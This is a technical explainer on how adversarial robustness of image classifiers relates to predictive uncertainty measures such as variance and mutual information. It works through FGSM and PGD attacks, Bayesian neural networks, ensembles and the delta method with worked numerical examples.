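# Adversarial robustness and uncertainty estimation: how sensitivity to small input changes relates to predictive variance

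## What are adversarial examples and predictive uncertainty, and how is each measured?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Uncertainty estimation assigns each of a model's answers a number that tracks how likely that answer is to be wrong. The two developed as largely separate subfields of deep learning, the first borrowing from computer security and optimisation, the second mostly from Bayesian statistics. An image classifier fails at both tasks if it puts 97% of its probability on the wrong class after a change that leaves the image easy for a person to recognise. Since 2017 researchers have asked whether one underlying problem produces both failures, so that a model with good uncertainty estimates would also resist attack, or would at least report high uncertainty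 when attacked.

### A classifier and its input gradient

Take a network that reads handwritten digits. The standard dataset, MNIST, consists of grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so an input x is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The network, with weights w, turns x into ten scores, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities p(c | x, w), one for each class c, that sum to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and people often read that probability as the model's confidence. Training adjusts w to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which for true class y is

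L(x, y) = −log p(y | x, w).

A probability of 0.9 on the true class costs 0.105, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.303. (Logarithms here are natural, so entropies come out in nats.)

Training needs the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights. The same kind of computation, with the weights held fixed, yields the gradient with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓL: 784 numbers, each the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel gets brighter. For a small change δ,

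L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇ₓL · δ.

To first order, the size of this gradient is the model's input sensitivity. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the dot product is largest when every pixel changes by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. The loss then increases by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. With 784 entries averaging 0.01 in absolute value and ε = 0.1, the increase is 0.78, or about 0.001 per pixel. In the linear approximation, this lowers a probability of 0.9 on the true class to about 0.41.

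*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that fairly linear behaviour in a space of many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. If each of a linear function's n inputs can change by at most ε, and its weights have average size m, the output can change by up to εmn. This limit grows with n even when ε is fixed. Earlier hypotheses had attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

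### Attacks within a budget

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly changed so that the model gives a wrong answer. The change must stay within a perturbation budget, which consists of a norm and a maximum value ε. Under the max norm, ε caps the change to each pixel, and under the Euclidean norm, it caps the square root of the summed squared changes. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) uses common max-norm budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A change of 0.3 is visible, but people can still read the digit because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink. The budget is an imperfect proxy for whether a person would give the same answer before and after the change.

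With the budget fixed, the attacker's problem is to find the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes the linear approximation at its word and makes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

For logistic regression, a linear two-class model, this is exactly the worst perturbation in the max-norm box. For a deep network it isn't, because the gradient changes along the way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as an attack built for speed and not for finding the closest adversarial example. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each of many smaller steps:

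xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size and Π moves the point back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, and PGD became the usual first test.

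The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. An attack proves that adversarial examples exist when it finds them, but a weak attack can miss them, so the measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Some methods avoid the search by proving a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class. The most widely used defence is adversarial training. At each step, projected gradient descent (PGD) finds a damaging version of the training image, and training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that version. Mądry and colleagues used this method to reach 89% robust accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

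### From one set of weights to many

Everything so far assumed a single w. But many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and they may disagree elsewhere. A Bayesian neural network keeps all of them in play. It starts from a prior distribution p(w), usually a plain Gaussian, and Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior given the training data D:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w).

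The prediction averages over the posterior. Since nobody can compute that integral exactly for a neural network, a finite set of M weight settings replaces it:

p̄(c) = ∫ p(c | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(c | x, wₘ).

The methods differ in where the wₘ come from.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the posterior by treating the network's weights as the position of a moving particle. The gradient pushes the particle towards probable regions, and its position after a long trajectory becomes the next sample. In the limit, the samples follow the posterior exactly. The method requires a lot of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on 512 of Google's TPU chips, and one sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They offered it as a reference for checking methods that need less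 computation.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that newer samplers, started from an already trained network, need about as much additional computation as the training did. They collect results for models with up to 218 million sampled parameters (part of an 8-billion-parameter language model). The paper advocates sampling, though the accuracy gain over an ensemble on CIFAR-10 was one percentage point. The samplers they favour also omit the correction step that removes discretisation error, because they consider other errors larger in practice.

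Variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution from a simple family, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight. It adjusts the means and widths to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the approximation and the posterior. This doubles the number of parameters, and the approximation tends to concentrate around one of many solutions, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

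Monte Carlo dropout requires even less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units to prevent overfitting. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) left it on at test time, ran the same input through the network repeatedly and used the spread of the outputs to measure uncertainty. They showed that training with dropout amounts to variational inference in a related probabilistic model, so a network trained this way already provides an approximate posterior. Monte Carlo dropout also explores only the neighbourhood of one solution.

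A deep ensemble is several networks, often five, that start from different random weights and are trained on the data in different orders. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, presented it as an alternative to Bayesian methods. An ensemble is not in general a sample from the posterior, but Izmailov and colleagues found that its predictions were closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than standard variational inference's were. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also added FGSM examples to the training data, with ε at 1% of the input range, to smooth the predicted probabilities around each training point.

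### Attacking an average

When a model's prediction averages over weights, an attacker can use either the loss of the average prediction, −log p̄(y), or the average of the individual losses as the objective. Däubener and Fischer (2022) point out in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* that the gradients of the two objectives are equal when the loss is linear in the model's outputs but generally differ for cross-entropy.

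The model acts on the averaged prediction, so the first objective is the right one. Suppose two draws of the weights give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, for an average of 0.455. Lowering the second probability from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the average loss by 1.15 but reduces the averaged probability by less than 0.005. Lowering the first from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the average loss by only 0.29 but reduces the averaged probability by 0.2. An attack on the average loss therefore favors the draw that is already wrong, even though changing it barely affects the averaged prediction.

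Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, encountered this problem in a defence that adds random noise to the input rather than drawing weights from a distribution. Earlier work had attacked the average loss of the same defence and found the attack ineffective. They found that attacking the loss of the average prediction worked much better. They used up to 128 noise draws to estimate each gradient, and further draws added little.

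The number of draws matters because a gradient from a single draw is noisy, and a noisy attack makes the target look robust. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (2019) re-examined an adversarially trained Bayesian network that had seemed more robust than its ordinary counterpart. After averaging the attack gradient over many draws and tuning the ordinary network's training better, it found that the Bayesian network was no longer significantly more robust. Because it made both changes at once, it's hard to say how much each contributed. The comment also averaged the gradients of the individual losses, which Feng and colleagues consider the weaker attack. They recommend using the gradient of the loss of the average prediction, and found ten posterior draws per step sufficient in their own experiments.

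### Variance, entropy and mutual information

Given M sets of class probabilities for one input, the simplest summary of their spread is the predictive variance. It is calculated by finding the variance of p(c | x, wₘ) across the M models for each class, then combining these variances across classes. *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks* (Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis, 2019) adds them, while *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) averages them, so the two results differ by a constant factor. Both measure spread across models for a fixed input, which is different from spread caused by adding noise to the input.

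Predictive entropy starts from the averaged probabilities:

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(c) log p̄(c), summed over the classes c.

It is zero when one class has all the probability and 0.693 for an even split between two. It measures total uncertainty and is blind to the cause. The mutual information score subtracts the part that each model has on its own:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ).

Formally, this score is the information about the weights that someone would gain by learning the true label. If every model gives the same probabilities, learning the label gives no evidence for one model over another, so the score is zero.

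The subtraction is the usual way to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data: the best forecast for a fair coin is one half, however many tosses one has seen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data could reduce it. The average entropy of the individual models stands for the first and the mutual information for the second. Five two-model ensembles on a two-class problem show how the scores behave:

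| Probability of class 1 from each model | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance of each class probability | Approximate mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.16 | 0.320 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.102 | 0.04 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.135 | 0.127 | 0.0075 | 0.0004 | 0.0069 |
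| 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.693 | 0.692 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |

The first two ensembles have the same predictive entropy, but in one, both models give the two classes equal probability, while in the other, each model gives a fairly high probability to a different class.

Variance and mutual information rise and fall together in the table, and Smith and Gal gave a reason. They replaced log p by p − 1, the first term of its Taylor series around p = 1, and the mutual information collapsed into the sum of the class variances. For the pair 0.9 and 0.5 that gives 0.08. The step is crude, because for small p the logarithm heads to minus infinity while p − 1 stops at −1. Expanding p log p around the mean p̄(c) does better. The first-order terms cancel, since deviations from a mean average to zero, and the second derivative of p log p is 1/p. What remains is

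MI ≈ Σ Var(c) / (2 p̄(c)), summed over the classes c.

For 0.9 and 0.5, the means are 0.7 and 0.3, and both variances are 0.04. The approximation is therefore 0.04/1.4 + 0.04/0.6 = 0.095, compared with an exact value of 0.102. This is the last column of the table.

The last two ensembles have the same variance, but mutual information is about nine times larger for the one whose models are nearly certain, because the same spread adds more to mutual information when a class's mean probability, the denominator, is small. Variance and mutual information are nearly interchangeable for inputs of similar confidence, but they can rank a confident input and an unconfident one differently.

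Entropies are never negative, so mutual information can't exceed the predictive entropy. Smith and Gal, who favoured mutual information for detecting adversarial examples, noted that an attack that makes the averaged prediction confident in a wrong class therefore also forces the mutual information down. If the averaged prediction gives one of two classes a probability of 0.99, the mutual information is at most 0.056 nats.

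Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model class and the input features. They also relay the criticism that mutual information stays low when models disagree but each is unsure. For example, if two binary classifiers give the same class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, they predict opposite classes, but the mutual information is only 0.020.

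### How to judge an uncertainty score

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency, so 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. The common measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, and its value depends on the choice of bins. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that outputs 0.5 for every input of a balanced two-class problem is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the classes apart. Calibration is also averaged over a particular set of inputs, and an attacker chooses the inputs, so good calibration on clean test images does not guarantee good calibration on perturbed ones.

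In selective prediction, the model answers when its uncertainty score is below a threshold and abstains otherwise. If the score is good, accuracy on the remaining inputs rises as the threshold is lowered. Feng and colleagues test this on an even mix of clean and adversarial images and average the accuracy over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If the model classifies every clean image correctly and every adversarial one incorrectly, the average is 87.5% with a perfect score, which makes the model reject all the adversarial images first. It is 50% with random rejection and 12.5% if the model rejects all the clean images first.

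Detection means deciding only whether an input is adversarial. Sheikholeslami and colleagues, for example, flag any input whose predictive variance exceeds a threshold. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. If three clean images score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30 and three adversarial ones score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, the adversarial image scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the adversarial inputs tend to look more certain than the clean ones. An AUROC is specific to one attack, and a different attack on the same model can give a very different value.

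The 97% in the opening example is close to a published result. With ε = 0.25, FGSM made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, at an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training cut the error rate to 17.9%, but the average confidence on the remaining errors was still 81.4%. These figures are softmax outputs of single networks, and Gal and Ghahramani warn against reading such outputs as model confidence, because one fitted function can extrapolate to a probability near 1 where other functions that fit the data equally well would give different predictions. Plausible models might therefore disagree on adversarial images, and a score based on that disagreement might detect what the softmax misses. In the notation above, the attacker changes x and keeps w fixed, while predictive variance compares outputs across different w at the same x.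 The question is whether the inputs where a model's output is sensitive to small changes in x also tend to be those where it varies across plausible w.

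## Does high variance across plausible models mean high sensitivity to the input?

High variance across plausible models need not mean high sensitivity to the input, as linear regression shows. A linear model predicts f = w · x, so its sensitivity to the input is the weight vector w. If the weights are uncertain, with mean w̄ and covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each weight and how the weights vary together, then the variance of the prediction is xᵀΣx. This formula does not include the mean weights, which determine what an attacker can achieve. In ordinary regression with label noise σ², Σ equals σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where the rows of X are the training inputs. A steep line and a flat line fitted to the same inputs with the same noise therefore have the same predictive variance everywhere.

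### The delta method

A neural network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights, but for weights close to their mean a linear approximation may do:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w̄) + ∇_w f · (w − w̄).

Here f is one number, such as the score or the probability of a class, and ∇_w f is its gradient with respect to the weights. Taking the variance over w gives

Var f(x, w) ≈ (∇_w f)ᵀ Σ (∇_w f).

This is the delta method. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, trace it to eighteenth-century work on how measurement errors propagate, and credit Denker and LeCun with applying it to neural network outputs in 1990. In their example, a model estimates a patient's chance θ of surviving one year, and a doctor wants to know the ten-year chance, θ¹⁰. The patient's data stay fixed, but the estimate of θ is uncertain. If θ is 0.9 with a standard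 deviation of 0.02, the derivative 10θ⁹ is 3.87, so the ten-year figure of 0.35 has a standard deviation of about 0.077.

So predictive variance is a kind of sensitivity, but sensitivity to the weights. (The same expansion for random noise in x, with w fixed, would give a variance proportional to the squared input gradient.)

The approximation is good when the posterior is close to a Gaussian whose covariance shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N training examples. The error then shrinks like N^−1.5, faster than the variance. The theorems that guarantee this kind of posterior require conditions, such as a unique optimum, that nobody has established for neural networks, but the approximation can still work in practice. Schmitt and colleagues retrained a reduced version of the weather model GraphCast and estimated the uncertainty of 252 quantities derived from its forecasts, such as rainfall over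 an area. The delta method gave results similar to those of dropout and ensembles with a single gradient computation, though ensembles were best on average.

### What the two gradients share

The gradients with respect to weights and inputs are not unrelated, because the first layer of a network multiplies its weights by the input. Write W for the first-layer weight matrix and h = Wx for the layer's result before any nonlinearity. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to h, which depends on the rest of the network. The chain rule gives

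∇_W f = g xᵀ and ∇ₓf = Wᵀ g.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, combine these into a bound:

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f‖.

If the weights are not too large and the input is not too small, a small weight gradient implies a small input gradient. But a small input gradient does not imply a small weight gradient, because Wᵀ can shrink or cancel a large g, the gradient with respect to Wx.

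They also trained many networks on images of clothing and on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate and batch size, and found a strong correlation between the typical sizes of the two gradients. Each point in that comparison is one network, with gradient sizes averaged over its training images. Networks whose outputs change steeply with the weights therefore tend to have outputs that change steeply with the input, but the correlation does not show that, within one network, the inputs with high predictive variance are the sensitive ones.

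A large weight gradient does not by itself mean a large variance, because the delta method's variance also depends on the weight covariance Σ. In a linearised model with Σ = σ²(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, where the rows of Φ are the weight gradients at the training inputs, the variances at those inputs add up to σ² times the number of weights. If all the gradients double, Σ shrinks by a factor of four and every variance stays the same.

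The size of a weight gradient also depends on which weights are used to represent a function. Take f(x) = a · ReLU(wx), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At x = 1 with a = 1 and w = 2, the gradient with respect to (a, w) is (2, 1), and its squared length is 5. With a = 0.1 and w = 20, the function is identical and the input gradient is still 2, but the weight gradient is (20, 0.1), with a squared length of about 400. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, removes this redundancy before measuring the gradient and proves a bound of the same form as Ma and Ying's. The bound applies to single-output networks that fit their training data exactly under squared loss, and it includes a constant, assumed to exist, that relates the new gradient to the first-layer one. The delta method avoids the problem as long as Σ changes along with the weights, because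 the scaling factors cancel.

How much do variance and input sensitivity then have in common at a single input? Suppose the rows of W have independent errors, each with covariance S. The first layer's contribution to the predictive variance is

‖g‖² · xᵀSx,

while a small change δ to the input moves the output by g · Wδ. Both contain g. If f is the probability p from a two-class softmax, g includes the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Variance and sensitivity both drop when the model is confident, and this alone can produce a correlation between them across inputs. The remaining factors have no such link. The variance depends on how uncertain the weights are along x, and the response to an attack depends on how large the weights are along δ.

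### Mean shift and disagreement

The comparison so far has been at one fixed input. An attacker moves the input, and then there is an exact relation. For a perturbation δ, let Δ(w) = f(x + δ, w) − f(x, w) be the change in the output of the model with weights w. By the definition of variance,

E[Δ²] = (E[Δ])² + Var(Δ),

where the averages run over the sampled models. The left-hand side is the mean squared change in the individual models' outputs. On the right, E[Δ] is the change in the average prediction, since the average of the differences is the difference of the averages. So the mean squared change is the squared mean shift plus the models' disagreement about the change. Nothing here is an approximation, and the identity holds for posterior samples, dropout masks and ensembles alike.

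When δ is small, the identity can be written in terms of gradients. If the input gradients of the sampled models have mean μ and covariance C, then

E[Δ²] ≈ (μ · δ)² + δᵀCδ.

A Bayesian classifier acts on the averaged prediction, so an attacker gains from the mean shift, and the best small change under the max norm follows the signs of μ. The disagreement can show up as uncertainty. Two sets of models can have equally sensitive members and differ completely in how that sensitivity divides between the two terms. (Some theory of Bayesian networks studies a limit in which μ vanishes, so that only disagreement remains.)

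Disagreement about the change is not yet the quantity that a detector measures, which is the predictive variance at the perturbed input. Getting there takes a covariance term:

Var f(x + δ) = Var f(x) + Var(Δ) + 2 Cov(f(x), Δ).

The covariance can be negative, in which case a perturbation that the models disagree about can lower the predictive variance. Suppose two input features have a correlation of 0.98 in the training data. The data then determine the sum of their weights much more precisely than the difference, and the errors in the two weights have a correlation of −0.98. Give each weight a variance of 1 and start from x = (1, 0), where the predictive variance is 1. Raising the second feature by 0.5 changes the predictive variance to 1 + 0.25 − 0.98 = 0.27, and lowering it by 0.5 gives 1 + 0.25 + 0.98 = 2.23. The models disagree equally about the two changes, each of which has a variance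 of 0.25. Raising the second feature moves the input towards the pattern in the training data, where the features rise together, and lowering it moves the input away from that pattern.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports an attack designed to quadruple the predictive variance of a Bayesian regression model while keeping the mean fixed. The model was trained on a large sample with features correlated at about 0.98. The attack raised the variance but also moved the mean. An attack of the same strength could not change the variance of a model trained with uncorrelated features.

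### A model with two weights

For example, a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might have independent weights, where w₁ has mean 2 and variance 0.01. At the input x = (1, 0), the prediction then has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. Adding the perturbation (0, 0.5) to the input changes the prediction by 0.5w₂, so the change depends only on the second weight.

| Second weight | Mean prediction | Squared mean shift | Disagreement about the change | Predictive variance |
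| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearned: mean 0, variance 1 | 2 → 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Firmly learned: mean 3, variance 0.01 | 2 → 3.5 | 2.25 | 0.0025 | 0.01 → 0.0125 |

If x₂ was always zero in the training data, the data contain no information about w₂, and its posterior is the prior. The sampled models then respond to the perturbation in random ways that average out, and the variance rises by a factor of 26. If the data instead determine that w₂ is about 3, the models all respond similarly. The average prediction moves by 15 of its original standard deviations, but the variance rises by a factor of only about 1.25.

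The example becomes a classifier if the sign of the output decides the class. An attacker facing the firmly learned weight then lowers x₂ instead of raising it. At x₂ = −0.67 the mean is close to zero and the sampled models split about evenly between the classes, so an uncertainty score based on class probabilities would be high. At x₂ = −1 the mean is −1, the standard deviation is 0.14, and almost all of the models give the wrong class. A detector based on disagreement about the class would therefore catch an attack that stops at the boundary but miss one that goes slightly further.

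Predictive variance thus rises in directions that training left undetermined, but hardly changes in brittle directions that training fixed firmly. A direction is brittle if a small change along it that doesn't matter to a person changes the output a lot.

Training data leave many directions undetermined in real networks. In MNIST, the corner pixels are always black, so the first-layer weights attached to them never affect the training loss. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves that the posterior of such a weight equals its prior if the prior treats it as independent of the other weights. Ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushes the weight towards zero. When noise brightens a corner pixel, the change has little effect on the ordinary network, but each network sampled from the posterior multiplies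 it by a random weight. The same happens when noise breaks any linear relation that holds among the inputs throughout the training data, and an always-black pixel is the simplest case of such a relation.

On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest pixelation, a network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo got 44% right, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network, although the sampled network was more than five percentage points better on clean images. In the linear example, the unlearned weight left the mean prediction unchanged, but in a network with nonlinear units the mean can change. If a ReLU unit's input is zero and a pixel with a random weight of variance 1 rises to 0.5, the unit's average output rises from 0 to about 0.2, because the ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Disagreement in one layer can therefore shift the mean in the next. The image corruptions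 are random and much larger than a typical adversarial budget, and whether the variance rose enough to give a warning can't be determined from accuracy alone.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with low variance in the directions orthogonal to the training data, which improved accuracy under such corruptions. In the two-weight model, this means giving the unlearned weight a mean of 0 and a variance of, say, 0.01. The perturbation then leaves the mean at 2 and raises the variance only to 0.0125. Perturbing the firmly learned weight gives the same variance, so the variance doesn't distinguish the harmless case from the dangerous one.

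A single network has no average to protect it in unlearned directions. By the first-layer formula, each gradient step changes W by a multiple of g xᵀ, so it can only add combinations of training inputs to the rows of W. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study data confined to a linear subspace that leaves ℓ of the d input dimensions unused. In those dimensions the first-layer weights keep their random initial values for as long as training lasts. They prove that, with high probability, the input gradient orthogonal to the data has a length of at least

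√(kℓ / 2md),

where k of the m hidden units are active. With half the units active and half the dimensions unused, that is 0.35, in a setting where inputs have length around √d and outputs grow only slowly with d. A small change in an unused direction should therefore be enough to flip the prediction.

Melamed and colleagues prove that such a change exists, but their proof also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d). No network with more than three hidden units meets this condition for images of 784 pixels. The bound on the gradient does not need the condition. Starting from smaller weights or adding enough weight decay made the networks more robust in these directions.

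Averaging an ensemble of such networks removes part of the vulnerability. Suppose M networks are identical except that each has its own random w₂, left over from initialisation, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of the M weights has variance 1/M. For the perturbation of 0.5, the expected squared shift in the average prediction is therefore 0.25/M, and the rest of the 0.25 expected squared change is disagreement between the networks. With five networks these are 0.05 and 0.20, so a fifth of the mean squared change still moves the average prediction, and an attacker who can see the five networks can exploit it. With a hundred networks the share falls to 1%.

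Averaging over models does not remove a gradient that they all share. In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked a Bayesian neural network on MNIST using PGD with a max-norm budget of 0.3. Its accuracy fell to 0.9%, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, they used a public collection of adversarial images computed on other networks, which lowered the Bayesian network's accuracy from 89.1% on clean images to 24.5%. Because these images were computed without any of the sampled weights, they could not exploit the quirks of individual samples, so they must have pushed most of the samples the same way. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) had earlier tried to measure how many orthogonal directions fool separately trained models at once. However, the design of Bender and colleagues' networks exaggerates the agreement,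 because only the later layers had random weights. All the samples therefore shared their early layers, and unlearned first-layer weights could not add to the variance.

Their defence tries to make input changes that would shift the sampled networks' average prediction cause disagreement among the networks instead. It scales each network's input gradient to length one. The squared means of the gradient entries and their variances across networks then add up to one, so lowering the means with a penalty raises the total variance. With this penalty, accuracy under PGD on MNIST rose to 55.2%, and a further penalty against gradients concentrated on a few pixels raised it to 94.0%. But adversarial images computed on other networks cut that last model's accuracy to 54.3%, so its true robust accuracy cannot be higher than that. Bender and colleagues suspected that the penalties had partly made the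 gradients harder for an attacker to follow. On CIFAR-10, the penalty on the means alone raised accuracy under PGD only from 5.6% to 6.1%. The scaling may be part of the problem, since it discards the gradients' lengths. Two opposite gradients of lengths 10 and 1 average to zero after scaling, but their unscaled average has length 4.5.

### Scores computed from gradients

Several recent methods estimate uncertainty from the gradients of one trained network, which avoids the computation needed for sampling and more closely resembles an adversarial attack. *CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) inserts a small module after one layer of a trained network. The module is trained to change that layer's features as much as possible while leaving the network's prediction almost the same. At test time, the epistemic score is the change in prediction that remains. To first order, this is the gradient of the output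 with respect to the features, multiplied by the change in the features, which Xu and Fan summarise as sensitivity times deviation. The score therefore resembles input sensitivity, measured at an inner layer, more than it resembles variance over weights.

They justify the score as a measure of epistemic uncertainty by matching input changes to weight changes. A first layer gives the same result for a changed input x + δ as for changed weights W + ΔW if ΔW x = Wδ. Such a match exists for practically any input change, but predictive variance reflects only weight changes that are plausible under the posterior. In the two-weight model with the firmly learned weight, raising w₁ from 2 to 3.5 has the same effect at x as the perturbation. But w₁ has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the matching value is 15 standard deviations from the mean. With the unlearned weight, whose mean is 0, the match requires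 no change in w₁, yet the variance rises.

Xu and Fan also argue that the weight gradient of the output vanishes near the training data in a well-trained model. In a linear model, however, that gradient is x regardless of training, and variance is low near the training data because Σ is small in the directions of the training inputs.

The method's epistemic score did well on some tasks. On photographs of skin lesions, it detected the network's errors with an AUROC of 0.855, compared with 0.829 for Monte Carlo dropout. On a glaucoma dataset it reached only 0.769, below the 0.829 of a Bayesian network. It separated that dataset's eye photographs from those of another collection with an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.733 for dropout. None of these tests involved an attacker. Because the score contains a gradient of the output, it could behave quite differently on inputs that an attacker chose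 by following gradients.

*General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* does list adversarial robustness among the interpretations of its formula, but the word has another meaning there. Its adversary adds a training example at the test input z with a label that is wrong by an amount b, and the network then trains on the enlarged dataset. If the extra example has a small weight e in the loss, the prediction at z moves by approximately

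e · |b| · (∇_w f)ᵀ Σ (∇_w f),

where Σ is the inverse of the loss's curvature matrix divided by N. The effect of a bad label is thus proportional to the predictive variance. This makes sense, because a prediction that the data barely constrain is easy for one more data point to move. It is a result about corrupted training data, known as poisoning, and the test input never changes. In the two-weight model, the same bad label would do 26 times as much damage at the perturbed input as at the original one if the second weight is unlearned, but only 1.25 times as much if it is firmly learned. The firmly learned weight is the one that makes the model vulnerable to adversarial examples.

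*Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) adapts two classical estimators from linear regression by replacing the input features with a network's weight gradients. Both estimate how much a prediction would vary if the training data had been different. Ho assumes the same level of label noise for every input. HeC3 uses each training example's error, adjusted to approximate the error if the model had trained without that example.

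To separate scarce data from noisy data, they gave one original MNIST class random labels and left another out of the training set. The ratio of HeC3 to Ho identified test images from the noisy class with an AUROC of 0.97. Ho alone identified images from the missing class with an AUROC of 0.80, which fell to 0.69 when the experiment used images of clothing. In detecting a residual network's errors on CIFAR-10, Ho and HeC3 scored 0.85 and 0.86, close to the 0.88 of a ten-network ensemble. They took minutes to compute, while the ensemble took hours to train.

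The formula for Ho shows how much predictive variance depends on the choice of plausible models. Let F be the sum over the training examples of the weight gradient times its own transpose, and λ the strength of the weight decay. Each eigenvalue m of F measures how much the training data constrain the weights in the corresponding direction. Ho multiplies the squared gradient in that direction by σ²m/(m + λ)², while the corresponding Bayesian posterior multiplies it by σ²/(m + λ). With σ² = λ = 1, the two nearly agree in a well-constrained direction with m = 99, where Ho gives 0.0099 and the posterior 0.01. In a barely constrained direction with m = 0.01, Ho gives 0.0098 and the posterior 0.99.

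The two-weight model with an unlearned second weight has m = 99 for the first weight and m = 0 for the second. The perturbation raises the posterior variance from 0.01 to 0.26, but Ho stays at 0.0099 and HeC3 is also unchanged. Weight decay sets an unlearned weight to zero whatever the training labels are, so it would be zero in every model retrained on new data of the same kind. The missing class in the MNIST experiment is a milder case, presumably because its images share many features with the remaining classes. So even in unlearned directions, variance gives a warning only if the method keeps some spread in weights that the data do not determine. A posterior does this through its prior, and an ensemble without weight decay does it through its random starting points.

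## When does stability under random noise protect against a chosen perturbation?

Predictive variance compares many models at one input, whereas a noise test adds random noise to one model's input many times and measures the spread of the outputs. Stability in this test gives a proven guarantee against chosen perturbations if the model's answer is a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. For an ordinary network, stability gives no guarantee, but it often roughly predicts the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

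Let η be Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every input value, and let g be the input gradient ∇ₓf. For small noise,

f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + g · η, so Var f(x + η) ≈ σ²‖g‖².

The variance under noise is therefore the square of the input sensitivity, times a constant. In the two-weight model of the previous section, using the mean weights, it is (2² + 3²)σ² = 13σ² when the second weight is firmly learned and 4σ² when it is unlearned. Predictive variance ranked the two cases in the opposite order. The variance under noise does reflect the weight that an attacker can use, but a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so this variance is the same before and after an attack.

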